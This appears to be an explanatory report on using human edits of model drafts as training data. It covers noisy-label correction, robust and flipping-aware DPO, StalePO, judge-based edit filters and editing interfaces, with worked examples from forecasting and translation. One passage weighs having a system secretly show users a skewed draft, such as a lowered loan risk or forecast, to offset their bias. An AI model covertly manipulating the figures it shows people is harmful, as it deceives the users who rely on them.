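Fildes and colleagues warn that planners may put less effort into their edits if a computer changes them afterwards. Planners may also distort their edits to cancel out the correction.

Suppose a planner wants a final forecast of 140 and knows that the company will keep only 45% of the edit. The planner can get 140 by entering an edit of +89 instead of +40. When the company next refits its correction, it will find that edits are less reliable and keep only about 20% of them, so the planner will need an edit of nearly +200. If every planner exaggerated by the same factor, each refit would restore the right forecast until they adapted again. But if only some exaggerate, the company can't tell a genuine large edit from an inflated small one, and even a separate correction for each planner will lag behind changes in how much that planner exaggerates.

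Planners may have strong reasons to do this. Fildes and Goodwin describe how operations staff may overestimate demand to avoid running out of stock, while sales staff may prefer a low forecast they can beat. Correcting 140 to 117 removes 23 units that a planner may have wanted on the shelf. Goodwin's two-step procedure could reduce the conflict, because the company would set the safety margin openly and planners would no longer need to hide it in the forecast.

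Developers who only want training data can instead leave the planner's forecast in place and correct just the copy that the model learns from. The planner still gets 140 this month and has much less reason to exaggerate. The company still uses the biased forecast for now, but the next model's drafts should be better.

A system could instead change the draft before anyone sees it. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives the example of a loan manager who takes small risks of default too seriously. An algorithm that has learned this can show the manager a lower risk than it predicts.

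For the planner who overshoots by 23 units, the system could show a draft of 77 instead of 100. This would work perfectly if the planner always added 40. But if a draft's influence on the edited version is only 0.4, as in the earlier example, lowering the draft by 23 would lower the result by only about 9. The developer would also have to store both the model's prediction and the draft shown, since the planner would no longer be correcting the prediction itself. Planners who discovered the practice might well stop trusting the drafts, and their edits would then follow a new pattern that the developer would have to estimate again.

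## How can noisy-label methods be applied to edited text?

To apply noisy-label methods to edited text, we label each word the editor changed as wrong and each word the editor kept as right. If we know how often editors change right words and keep wrong ones, we can correct for these mistakes on average.

Suppose a draft contains 100 words, 20 of them wrong. An editor fixes 60% of the wrong words and needlessly changes 10% of the right ones.

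| | Changed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The editor changes 20 words, the same number that were wrong, but 8 of the changes are needless and 8 wrong words remain. The amount of editing looks right despite these errors.

This editor's transition matrix has the row (0.6, 0.4) for wrong words and (0.1, 0.9) for right ones. If w is the share of words that are wrong and c is the share that the editor changes, then

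c = 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w)

Inverting the matrix means solving this for w:

w = (c − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1)

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the general form of this relation for two-class labels. Here, the change rate equals the true error rate only when both are 20%. If the editor changes 12.5% of one model's words and 30% of another's, the true error rates are 5% and 40%. The second model's error rate is eight times the first's, although the editor changes its words only 2.4 times as often.

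The same rates show how much to trust each change. If 20% of the words in a draft are wrong, 60% of the changes are needed, but this falls to 24% if only 5% of the words are wrong, even though the editor is just as careful. A change to a better model's draft is therefore weaker evidence that the original word was wrong.

The estimated share of wrong words depends heavily on the assumed rates of changing right and wrong words. If the editor changed 20% of all words, and changes 5% of right words instead of 10%, then 27% of the words were wrong. If the editor changes 15% of right words, then 11% were wrong. If the editor changed right and wrong words equally often, the edits would give us no information about errors.

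### Word labels from real edits

Translation researchers have long produced such labels automatically. They align a machine translation with its corrected version and tag each word of the draft "OK" if the editor kept it or "BAD" if the editor deleted or replaced it. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of translations involving Indian languages, derives tags for 40,685 passages this way. On passages that already had published tags, the rule's tags matched them almost perfectly (0.963, where 1 is perfect). The agreement shows that the rule is consistent, but both sets of tags count every change as an error.

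Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) compared tags derived from edits against the errors people marked in the same translations. For *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, annotators scored each translation and highlighted the words that justified the score.

| Translations into English | Words tagged wrong from edits | Words marked wrong by annotators |
|---|---|---|
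| From Estonian | 26% | 18% |
| From Romanian | 22% | 13% |

If the annotators' marks are correct, these totals mean that editors needlessly changed at least about 10% of the right words, even if they fixed every wrong one. If they fixed only 60% of the wrong words in the Estonian translations, they changed about 19% of the right ones. But the marks are imperfect. Agreement between annotators on individual words was 0.45 for Estonian and 0.67 for Romanian, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

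Some of the excess comes from the tagging rule. The draft for one Romanian sentence was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The editor moved the date to the front and wrote that the troops were pursuing "the retreating Austrians". The rule can't represent a move, so it tagged every word of the draft as wrong. Most annotators had marked only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

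### Correcting the loss

A developer could use the labels to train an error detector, which estimates the probability that each word in a draft is wrong. A detector trained directly on the edits would learn which words editors change. Loss correction adjusts the training penalty so that the detector learns which words are wrong.

Let L_wrong be the penalty that the detector's estimate would get if the word were wrong, and L_right the penalty if it were right. The method of Natarajan and colleagues replaces the ordinary penalties with these:

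- For a changed word: 1.8 L_wrong − 0.8 L_right
- For a kept word: 1.2 L_right − 0.2 L_wrong

The coefficients come from inverting the transition matrix, and they make the penalty correct on average, though it is wrong for many individual words. Editors change 60% of wrong words and keep 40%, so the average penalty for a wrong word is 0.6(1.8 L_wrong − 0.8 L_right) + 0.4(1.2 L_right − 0.2 L_wrong), which equals L_wrong. The same calculation for right words gives L_right.

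Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extend this to any number of classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* and call it backward correction. They also describe forward correction, which adjusts the prediction and leaves the labels unchanged. If the detector gives a word a probability p of being wrong, the predicted probability that the editor changes it is 0.1 + 0.5p, and training compares this with whether the editor did. If editors change a certain kind of word 35% of the time, the detector fits the edits best by giving those words a 0.5 probability of being wrong.

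This also gives a simple rule that needs no new training method. A word is more likely wrong than right if editors like this one would change it more than 35% of the time, rather than 50%. Unequal error rates do more harm than equal ones because they shift this threshold. When both mistakes are equally common, the threshold stays at 50% and ordinary training works well. On one benchmark, Natarajan and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in each class, and accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 88.5%.

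Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections by replacing labels with particular wrong ones, such as "dog" for "cat". The table shows accuracy on clean data at their highest noise level. At that level, they flipped 40% of the film-review labels in one direction and 5% in the other, which is fairly close to the editor's 40% and 10%.

| Task | No correction | Forward, true rates | Forward, estimated rates |
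|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 58.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| Photos, 10 classes | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| Photos, 100 classes | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Correcting for label noise helps a great deal when the developer knows how often labels are wrong, but much of the gain can disappear when those rates have to be estimated from the noisy labels. The estimates rely on "perfect examples", cases that certainly belong to one class. For edits, these might be words so garbled that they must be wrong. If a model trained on the edits predicts that editors would change such words 95% of the time, the method assumes editors fix 95% of all wrong words. But editors notice garbled words far more often than swapped numbers, so this would greatly overstate how many errors they fix.

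A reference set avoids this problem, but the gain from correction can still be small. Patrini and colleagues also used a million photos of clothes with real labelling errors, and estimated the matrix from photos that had both a noisy and a checked label. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. The checked labels helped more as training data. Training on 50,000 checked photos alone gave 75.2%, and training on the noisy photos with correction and then on the checked ones gave 80.4%.

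*Label Noise* (2023) notes that models can still memorize noisy labels under forward correction, and proposes a lower limit on the training loss. Even a perfect detector can't predict which errors the editor will miss, so its loss in the example would be about 0.39 per word. A lower training loss would mean that the detector had started to memorize the editor's mistakes.

### Using several editors

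If several people edit the same draft, we can estimate their error rates without knowing which words were wrong. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It works as follows:

1. Guess which words are wrong, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each editor's transition matrix as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each word is wrong, giving more weight to reliable editors.
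4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose three editors all have the rates from the first example, and 20% of words are wrong. The probability that a word is wrong is then 98% if all three change it, 80% if two do, 23% if one does and 2% if none do.

The method needs at least three editors unless we add other assumptions. With one editor, we observe one number, the share of words changed, but have three unknowns: the share of wrong words and the editor's two error rates. Two editors give three numbers and five unknowns, while three editors give seven of each. Even then, swapping "right" and "wrong" everywhere fits the data equally well, so we have to assume that editors are more likely to change a wrong word than a right one.

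The method also assumes that editors make their mistakes independently, which is often false. All six unassisted translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues missed the same three planted acronyms. With the rates above, the method would give each acronym only a 0.2% probability of being wrong. Adding editors who miss the same errors would lower that probability further, making the estimate even less accurate.

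A simpler method from translation research is to count how many editors marked each word as an error. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) does this with up to six editors. Automatic error detectors matched these counts better as the number of editors increased, which suggests that a single editor's labels are a poor standard for judging a detector. But a count treats all editors as equally reliable, and it can't reveal an error that everyone missed.

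### Why one error rate is not enough

How often editors miss a wrong word or change a right one depends on the word, but the methods so far assume that both rates are the same for every word. Suppose 20% of the numbers in a set of drafts are wrong, and editors correct 25% of the wrong numbers and change 2% of the right ones. They then change 6.6% of all numbers. Estimating the error rate for numbers from the overall correction and change rates of 60% and 10% gives −7%, which is impossible. Using the rates for numbers gives the correct 20%.

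Labels on neighbouring words are also linked, because an editor who rewrites a five-word phrase makes one decision but changes five words. Labelling whole phrases would be more realistic, but someone would then have to decide where each phrase begins and ends.

Noise that varies from case to case is much harder to correct. If every word could have its own error rates, any set of edits would fit any set of true labels. A word that editors change 35% of the time could be usually wrong but hard to check, or always right but disliked by some editors. Developers therefore have to limit how the rates can vary, for example by estimating one matrix for short deletions and another for long additions.

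| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting the matrix | Both error rates | The rates are the same for every word |
| Loss correction | The matrix, or cases that certainly belong to each class | The same, and that the model does not memorize the noise |
| Dawid and Skene's method | At least three edits of each draft | Editors make mistakes independently |
| Case-dependent rates | Known answers for each type of edit, or features that predict mistakes | The types or features capture what makes editors err |

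The kind of change may be a useful feature for predicting label noise. *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features* (2016) uses a tool that separates synonyms and different forms of the same word from other replacements. A developer could estimate a separate noise rate for each kind, since replacing a word with a synonym is less likely to correct an error.

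### When the edited version is worse than the draft

Preference training uses one label for the whole text, which marks the edited version as better than the draft. Berger and colleagues describe such preferences as reliable "by construction", because editors know that their version should be an improvement. But editors can make a draft worse, in which case the label is flipped. The probability of a flip is ε.

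Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive a corrected loss for a known flip rate below one half in *Provably Robust DPO*:

[(1 − ε) L(y′ over y) − ε L(y over y′)] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary DPO loss, with the preferred text as its first argument. The formula is backward correction with the same error rate, ε, for both labels. If ε is 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for preferring the edited version minus 0.33 times the loss for preferring the draft. The corrected loss equals the loss on clean data when averaged over flipped and correct labels.

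Dividing by 1 − 2ε raises the paper's bound on the model's error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the model needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy pairs to match the accuracy it would reach with clean ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the preference labels. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. They also tested robust DPO on real preferences between chatbot answers, whose flip rate was unknown. With an assumed rate of 0.1, which worked best, it raised the model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

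### Flip rates that depend on size and direction

The forecasting data show how much flip rates can vary. In the table, ε is the share of planners' edits that went in the wrong direction.

| Edits | ε | Error factor, 1/(1 − 2ε) | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, larger downward | 0.21 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Manufacturers, larger upward | 0.26 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Manufacturers, smaller downward | 0.37 | 3.8 | 15 |
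| Manufacturers, smaller upward | 0.45 | 10 | 100 |
| Retailer, smaller upward | 0.64 | 3.6 after reversing the label | 13 |

A small upward edit by a manufacturer's planner is very weak evidence of which forecast is better. At the retailer, such edits were wrong more often than right, so the developer should reverse the label to prefer the draft, with a flip rate of 0.36.

A single average flip rate would not fix this. If a developer used 0.32 for all the manufacturers' edits, the small upward edits would still affect training like uncorrected labels with a 36% flip rate. For large downward edits, the correction would be too strong and make the model overconfident.

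These flip rates are also too low, because they leave out edits that moved the forecast in the right direction but more than twice as far as needed, which made it worse. At the pharmaceutical company that Petropoulos and colleagues studied, 49% of edits improved accuracy, so the overall flip rate was near one half. At that rate, training a model to prefer the edited version teaches it almost nothing.

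Flip rates for text may be lower. *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation* reports that a professional translator checked 311 corrections by non-professionals and judged that 87.1% improved the draft. Some of the others may have made no difference, so the flip rate was at most 12.9% and the error factor at most 1.35. But the drafts came from an older translation system. Current drafts leave less to improve, so a larger share of edits may now make the draft worse.

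Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the flip rate vary between pairs in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), minimizes

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to the stated preference. This is forward correction applied to pairs. A logistic regression estimates ε for each pair from the lengths of the texts, how probable the model finds them, and how strongly it prefers one to the other. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the preference reverses.

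The researchers simulated flips with a formula based on the same kinds of features, then gave FA-DPO only the lengths. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model ranked clean pairs correctly after training on the noisy ones.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO, one flip rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

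With 40% of labels flipped, correcting with a single flip rate for all pairs was worse than not correcting at all. This may be because robust DPO keeps strengthening the model's preference for the text labelled better, even when that preference is already strong. Predictable flips don't cancel this out the way random flips among similar pairs would. FA-DPO strengthens the preference less as the model becomes more confident.

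FA-DPO's advantage was smaller when another language model judged the texts that the trained models wrote. With 40% of the pairs flipped, its texts beat the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for DPO. The simulation also made flips unusually easy to detect, because it flipped a pair whenever a formula gave it a score above 0.8. The features therefore determined every flip, which made the flips more predictable than people's mistakes.

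FA-DPO measures the difference in length without its sign, so adding 50 words and deleting 50 look the same. That makes sense for ordinary preference data, where the order of the two texts is arbitrary. With edits, we know which text was the draft and can include the direction. If d is the number of words added minus the number deleted, a made-up example would be

ε = σ(−0.5 − 0.02|d| + 0.01d)

This gives a flip rate of 0.27 for adding 50 words, 0.12 for deleting 50, 0.35 for adding 10 and 0.31 for deleting 10.

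The developer should estimate these coefficients from a reference set, because the labels alone don't determine them. If the edited version is labeled as preferred 70% of the time, the true preference rate could be 70% with no labels flipped, or 90% with a quarter of them flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the flip rates converges, but only if the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. If the model had instead learned its editors' bias toward longer text, its probabilities would agree with their biased labels, and the method would not detect the errors.

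### What do the labels leave out?

None of these papers tested its correction on real edits. Natarajan et al. and Xu et al. used artificially flipped labels. Patrini et al. also used photos with real labelling errors, and Chowdhury et al. also used real choices between chatbot answers. The data from Sarti et al. would allow a test on real edits, because they include edits by 42 professional translators and separate judgments of the quality of their work.

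Such a test would also show how much it matters that a label leaves out most of an edit. A "changed" label doesn't include the new wording, which may also be wrong, as it sometimes was in Minder and colleagues' study. A larger matrix could have separate columns for "corrected" and "changed but still wrong", but someone would have to check the edits to tell the two apart.

Missing words are another problem, because the draft has no word there to label. Some datasets therefore also tag the gaps between words. A gap tag shows that the editor inserted something, but not whether it was a necessary "not" or an optional adjective.

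Labels also don't record how serious an error is. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a collection of edited translations, includes a translation that people rated as poor although it needed only one new word, and a highly rated one that an editor changed substantially. A detector that gives every word equal weight would rank the second translation as worse.

To improve the model that writes the drafts, a developer has to turn the labels into a training signal. Kreutzer and colleagues did this by rewarding the model for words that people accepted and penalizing it for words they marked. A developer could use the error rates to make these rewards less extreme. If a right word is worth +1 and a wrong word −0.5, a changed word in the first example should get 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, because there is a 40% chance that it was right. A kept word should get 0.85. The model can learn from these rewards which of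 its words to avoid, but it can learn what to write instead only from the edited text.

A preference label discards even more information. If an editor fixes ten clumsy phrases in an email and accidentally changes the meeting to the wrong day, the pair gets one label for all eleven changes. The model then learns something false about at least one change, whether or not label correction reverses the label.

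## How can training and the collection of edits be changed to limit the damage?

Developers often replace a model before they have collected many edits of its drafts, so they train the new model on edits of the old model's drafts. People fix only some of the problems in a draft, so an edited version of a weak draft may be worse overall than what the new model would have written, though it can still be better in a few respects. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, call this the "stale preference" problem and propose a training method for it, which they tested on Amazon's translation data.

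Suppose an old system translated product pages into stiff, formal Hindi. Editors replaced the formal words with everyday ones but left some clumsy sentences unchanged. The new model writes smooth sentences but still uses formal words, so the developer wants it to learn the everyday words without the clumsy sentences. SFT would teach it both, and could even make the faulty drafts more likely, as Berger and colleagues found.

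Dhaipule and colleagues compared 24,220 edited Hindi translations with both the old system's drafts and the new model's translations. The edited version was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments (sentences or short passages), closer to the new model's translation in 23.7%, and equally close to both in the rest. The researchers take this as confirmation that editors keep much of the old draft's wording.

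Some of the difference probably comes from anchoring, but these numbers can't show how much, because the researchers did not collect any translations made without a draft. Translators who never saw a draft might also choose words closer to the old system's. If they did so in 45% of segments, for example, anchoring would account for only about 10 of the 55 points.

### Learning from an edit without copying it

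StalePO's loss has three parts. As before, y is the draft and y′ is the edited version. The third symbol, z, is the new model's own translation, which the developer samples before training.

σ(r(y′)) − σ(r(y′) − r(y)) + λ max(0, log [π_ref(z | x) / π(z | x)])

r(y) = β( log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α D(y) )

The first part, σ(r(y′)) − σ(r(y′) − r(y)), lowers the probability of both the draft and the edited version, but lowers the draft's more. The table leaves out D and compares this part with DPO for two changes that produce the same gap between the texts.

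| Change in scores | DPO loss | First part of StalePO's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Edited version rises to 1, draft falls to −1 | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| Edited version falls to −1, draft falls to −3 | 0.13 | −0.61 |

DPO's loss is the same in both rows. StalePO's is much lower when both texts become less likely, so it tends to favor that outcome, although the push on the edited version can reverse once its score is far below zero.

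The second part, an anchor, penalizes a drop in the probability of z, the model's own translation. The penalty is 0.69λ if training halves that probability and zero if training raises it.

The third part, D, adds up the differences between the model's next-word probabilities before and after training at every position in a text. It is meant to keep changes small and local. Without it, the probability taken from the draft and the edited version could concentrate on a few words.

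The model learns from the difference between the draft and the edited version. The model's own text is the only text whose probability the loss explicitly protects.

### How well does StalePO work?

The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 Hindi edits, filtered to keep those that made the style more conversational or fixed punctuation. Another language model checked 5,000 new translations in seven categories, including style, fluency, accuracy and terminology. The table shows the change in the percentage of segments that passed, compared with the model before this training. The last column shows the change in BLEU, which here measures overlap with the edited versions.

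| Method | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +8.4 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.5 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| DPO with D | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +3.6 |
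| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | −1.0 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points. SFT barely improved style, although the researchers had chosen the edits for their style.

The downward push and the anchor achieved half the gain without D, so Dhaipule and colleagues go too far in concluding that all three parts are necessary. They also didn't test the anchor and D together without the downward push. They trained each method only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

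StalePO also made translations less accurate. The share that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points in the language model's evaluation and 3.5 in the translators'. The translators' detailed marks show that most of the loss came from minor cases of untranslated text, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Amazon's style guide calls for some English words, such as "enter", to be written in Hindi script instead of replaced with their formal Hindi equivalents. The model may have overgeneralized this rule and kept English words that it should have translated.

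In Turkish, the share passing all checks rose by only 4.6 points, though accuracy improved by 1.0. The new model was already better at Turkish, and the researchers used 10,000 unfiltered edits. No human evaluation supports the Turkish result. For both languages, company policy prevented the researchers from publishing the actual pass rates, so a gain of 14.9 points could be a rise from 20% to 35% or from 80% to 95%.

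The researchers note that StalePO can't help when the new model is already better than the edits in every way. It also isn't suitable when the edits are better overall, because the model should then copy them.

StalePO limits the harm from errors that editors left in place, but not from changes they shouldn't have made. If editors habitually delete a justified "probably", the edited version still counts as better than the draft, and the model learns to sound more certain than it should. A developer would still have to filter out or correct such edits.

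### Why are edited versions poor references?

SFT looks like the best method in the table by BLEU, and StalePO the worst. StalePO also came last on two other automatic metrics and second to last on a third. SFT trains the model to write like the edited versions, so it scores well when those versions are the references.

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose an old model forecasts 100 units, a planner changes this to 110, and customers buy 130. A new model that forecasts 128 is 2 units away from actual sales but 18 units away from the planner's number. A model that copies the planner is 20 units away from actual sales but would get a perfect score against the edit.

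*IndicQE-APE* found a similar problem when it tested three AI systems on translations from English into four Indian languages. Two of the systems edited existing drafts, and the third translated from scratch. The table shows how far the outputs were from the human-edited versions, so lower numbers are better.

| Language | Edits that changed nothing | Unedited draft | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
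| Hindi | 0.5% | 44.5 | 34.4 |
| Marathi | 12.2% | 26.1 | 36.5 |
| Tamil | 29.1% | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| Malayalam | 30.8% | 31.1 | 37.8 |

In three languages, the unedited drafts scored higher than the output of every system. When an editor changes nothing, the draft is identical to the reference, so no system can beat it. But CometKiwi, an automatic metric that uses no reference, scored the systems above the unedited drafts in 11 of 12 comparisons. CometKiwi can be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the systems improved the translations, but it shows that the choice of reference can reverse the result.

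References written without the model's draft can also give misleading scores. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) trained a model to make translations sound more natural. People judged the results better in every case, but BLEU fell on test sets whose references were translations of the source text. Such references tend to share the unnatural style that the model removed.

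*Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) observes that people who write reference corrections are often told to stay close to the original text. It recommends having people edit each system's own output instead. This removes the advantage a system gets from resembling an older draft, but a system can still score well by making errors that editors don't notice. A safer evaluation would combine planted errors, some translations written without a draft, and judges who don't see the edited versions.

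### Should a judge decide which edits to keep?

One way to remove bad edits is to keep only those that an independent judge considers improvements. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter at the AI company Cohere. One language model edits another's translation, and a judge scores both versions without a reference translation. Cohere trains on the pair only if the edited version scores clearly higher. The same filter would work on edits by people.

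Biased edits can still pass this kind of filter, as the planners' would, if each one improves the draft. The filter also evaluates the whole text at once, so a harmful change can pass alongside several good ones.

Jeong and colleagues avoid this second problem by judging each change to a hospital summary separately and undoing those that the patient's earlier records don't support. A stricter version of their filter also undoes changes that seem to reflect one doctor's taste.

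Nurse practitioners compared the original model's summaries for ten patients with those from models trained on different versions of the edits. The original model's summaries were better supported by the records than those of the model trained on raw edits in 80% of cases. When the edits went through the first filter, the trained model's summaries were at least as well supported as the original's in 90% of cases. With the stricter filter, this fell to 60%. Ten patients are too few to rank the two filters.

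In a larger automatic evaluation, removing more of the unsupported changes steadily made the trained model's summaries more faithful to the records. The summaries stayed almost as similar to what clinicians wrote, so most of the useful training signal was in the other changes. However, the same model, GPT-5.5, both simulated and filtered the edits. The main findings largely held when the team used Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter.

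### What bias does the judge add?

The judge replaces some of the editors' errors with its own. In the hospital study's sample for one of the three models, the filter agreed with experts on about 78% of decisions about whether the records supported a change, but on only 52% of decisions about whether a change was a matter of taste. The experts also often disagreed with each other about taste, so the stricter filter probably removes some useful edits and keeps some that reflect personal taste.

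A judge can also be less reliable for some kinds of text. In the translation trial by Sarti and colleagues, expert raters found large improvements after editing, but scores from the automatic metric XCOMET typically did not improve for biomedical texts, whatever the quality of the draft. A filter based on XCOMET would discard many good biomedical edits. Kocmi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with a language model as judge made translations worse in a few languages with little training data, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages.

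Using one passing score for every language adds another bias. Of the metrics tested in *IndicQE-APE*, CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi, was the best at ranking translations within a language, but its scores weren't comparable between languages. The same passing score could therefore be strict in one language and lenient in another. Comparing each edited version's score with that of its own draft avoids much of this problem.

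Judges may also favour text from models related to them, so Dhaipule and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family. A judge that favours the style of the model that wrote the drafts will reject some good human edits.

A filter can create a directional bias that the editors didn't have. Suppose people make 50 additions and 50 deletions, and 30 of each are improvements. If the judge that filters these edits is more lenient with additions, the filtered data will contain more additions than deletions.

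| Edits | Improvements kept | Harmful edits kept | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 27 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 39 |
| Deletions | 18 of 30 | 2 of 20 | 20 |

In this made-up example, the filter raises the share of improvements from 60% to 76%, but two thirds of the remaining edits are additions, so a model trained on them will tend to write longer text. None of these studies tests whether its judge treats additions and deletions differently. A developer can check by having experts assess a random sample of edits, including those the judge rejected, and calculating the judge's error rates separately for each size and direction of edit.

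### Asking for feedback before the edit

Developers can also change how they collect edits. Kreutzer and colleagues found that people leave far more sentences alone when they only mark errors than when they edit, but marks don't provide the right wording. Developers may therefore want to ask people to mark the errors first and then fix only those.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of edits that NVIDIA gathered in much this way. Three to five people wrote feedback on each response from a language model. The team kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most, and a different person edited the response to address them and summarized the changes. The team skipped responses that most reviewers considered perfect or useless, since perfect responses need no editing and useless ones need a complete rewrite.

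Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The team had these edits redone, so it had two edited versions of 3,274 responses. The edits that ignored the feedback shortened the responses by an average of 122 characters (about 7%), while those that followed it lengthened them by 32.5 (2%). Wang and colleagues suspect that editors preferred to cut because deleting is easier than writing.

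This is rare evidence that the collection process can change the direction of text edits. It doesn't show that the redone edits had the right length, because the team defined a good edit as one that followed the feedback. The feedback can be biased too. For programming tasks, the team encouraged reviewers to say whether the code had enough explanatory comments, and edited responses grew by an average of 782 characters. Wang and colleagues think added comments and explanations were part of the reason.

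### Does highlighting possible errors help?

Sarti and colleagues ran the best recent test of an editing interface. They grouped 24 professional translators by working speed, then randomly assigned the members of each group to see no highlights or one of three kinds. Automatic methods produced two of the kinds, and the third marked words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed.

Highlights helped translators catch more planted errors, but they also changed how much some translators edited. Italian translators who saw highlights based on earlier edits changed 37% of the highlighted text, while those who didn't see them changed only 18% of the same text. Dutch translators changed 26% with the highlights and 28% without them. Each group had only three translators, so individual habits may explain part of the difference between the languages.

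Highlights didn't make translators consistently faster. Most translators thought the highlights neither influenced their edits nor helped them find errors, although the Italian edits and the planted errors suggest otherwise. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on editors' opinions to decide whether an interface works. They should also record which highlights each editor saw, because an editor's error rate may differ with and without them.

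Language models can also overreact to such hints. In *In the Blind* (2026), GPT-5.5 edited translations that were mostly correct. It changed 99.5% of the documents when given automatic quality scores, and 99.9% when also given highlighted errors. A measure of preserved content fell from 0.863 to 0.839 with the scores alone and to 0.834 with both. It rose to 0.911 with a third prompt that requested minimal edits, described the scores as unreliable and specified the target language more clearly, though the experiment doesn't show which of these instructions helped.

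### Feedback, reasons and limits for forecasters

People may keep making harmful edits even after they are told that the edits do harm. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people kept making unnecessary changes to forecasts, even though a display showed that the changes reduced accuracy and cost them money. More specific feedback, such as "your upward edits are usually twice as large as needed", might work better because people would know what to change. In the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, forecasters couldn't easily see summaries of their past errors, so they had little chance to learn from them.

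Asking people for a reason could discourage edits that have no good basis. Three of the four forecasting systems in that study let people write notes, but people did so only occasionally and couldn't use the notes to explain their past edits. Fildes and colleagues recommend a standard list of reasons instead, though the companies didn't test the idea. The list would also let an analyst calculate the bias for each reason and find, say, that planners overestimate the effect of promotions but not of price changes.

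A ban on small edits is easy to enforce, but it raised the manufacturers' average errors when Fildes and colleagues simulated it. The table shows percentage errors before and after the ban, including median errors and the retailer's results.

| Edits | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 42.5% → 45.1% | 21.7% → 20.0% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 29.8% → 36.0% | 18.3% → 18.4% |
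| Retailer, upward | 47.7% → 47.3% | 41.8% → 35.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 23.6% → 27.0% | 19.4% → 21.3% |

The simulated ban on small edits did not help overall. It made downward edits worse by both measures but reduced the median error for upward edits, especially at the retailer, so a ban on small upward edits alone might be worth testing there. A real ban could work less well, because planners might enlarge their edits to get past the limit. A minimum edit size would make little sense for text, where a tiny edit, such as changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in an email, may be the most important one.

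A better rule may be to require evidence for every edit, whatever its size. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes such a system at the travel company Trip.com, where the editor is a language model agent, not a person. The agent can't overwrite the original forecast or past sales, and it can make only certain kinds of change, such as multiplying the forecast for a range of dates. For each proposed change, it records the event behind it, the dates affected, the expected direction and the supporting evidence. When sales figures arrive, the system compares them with the original and edited forecasts and stores what it should do differently next time.

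In a test on one Chinese air route during the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent reduced the average error from 857 tickets a day to 102. Most of this gain probably came from information about the previous year's holiday, which the original forecast hadn't used properly. The test didn't include an agent that could edit freely, so it doesn't show that the restrictions improved accuracy. People might also respond to the restrictions differently than the agent did, for instance by choosing whichever reason is quickest to enter.
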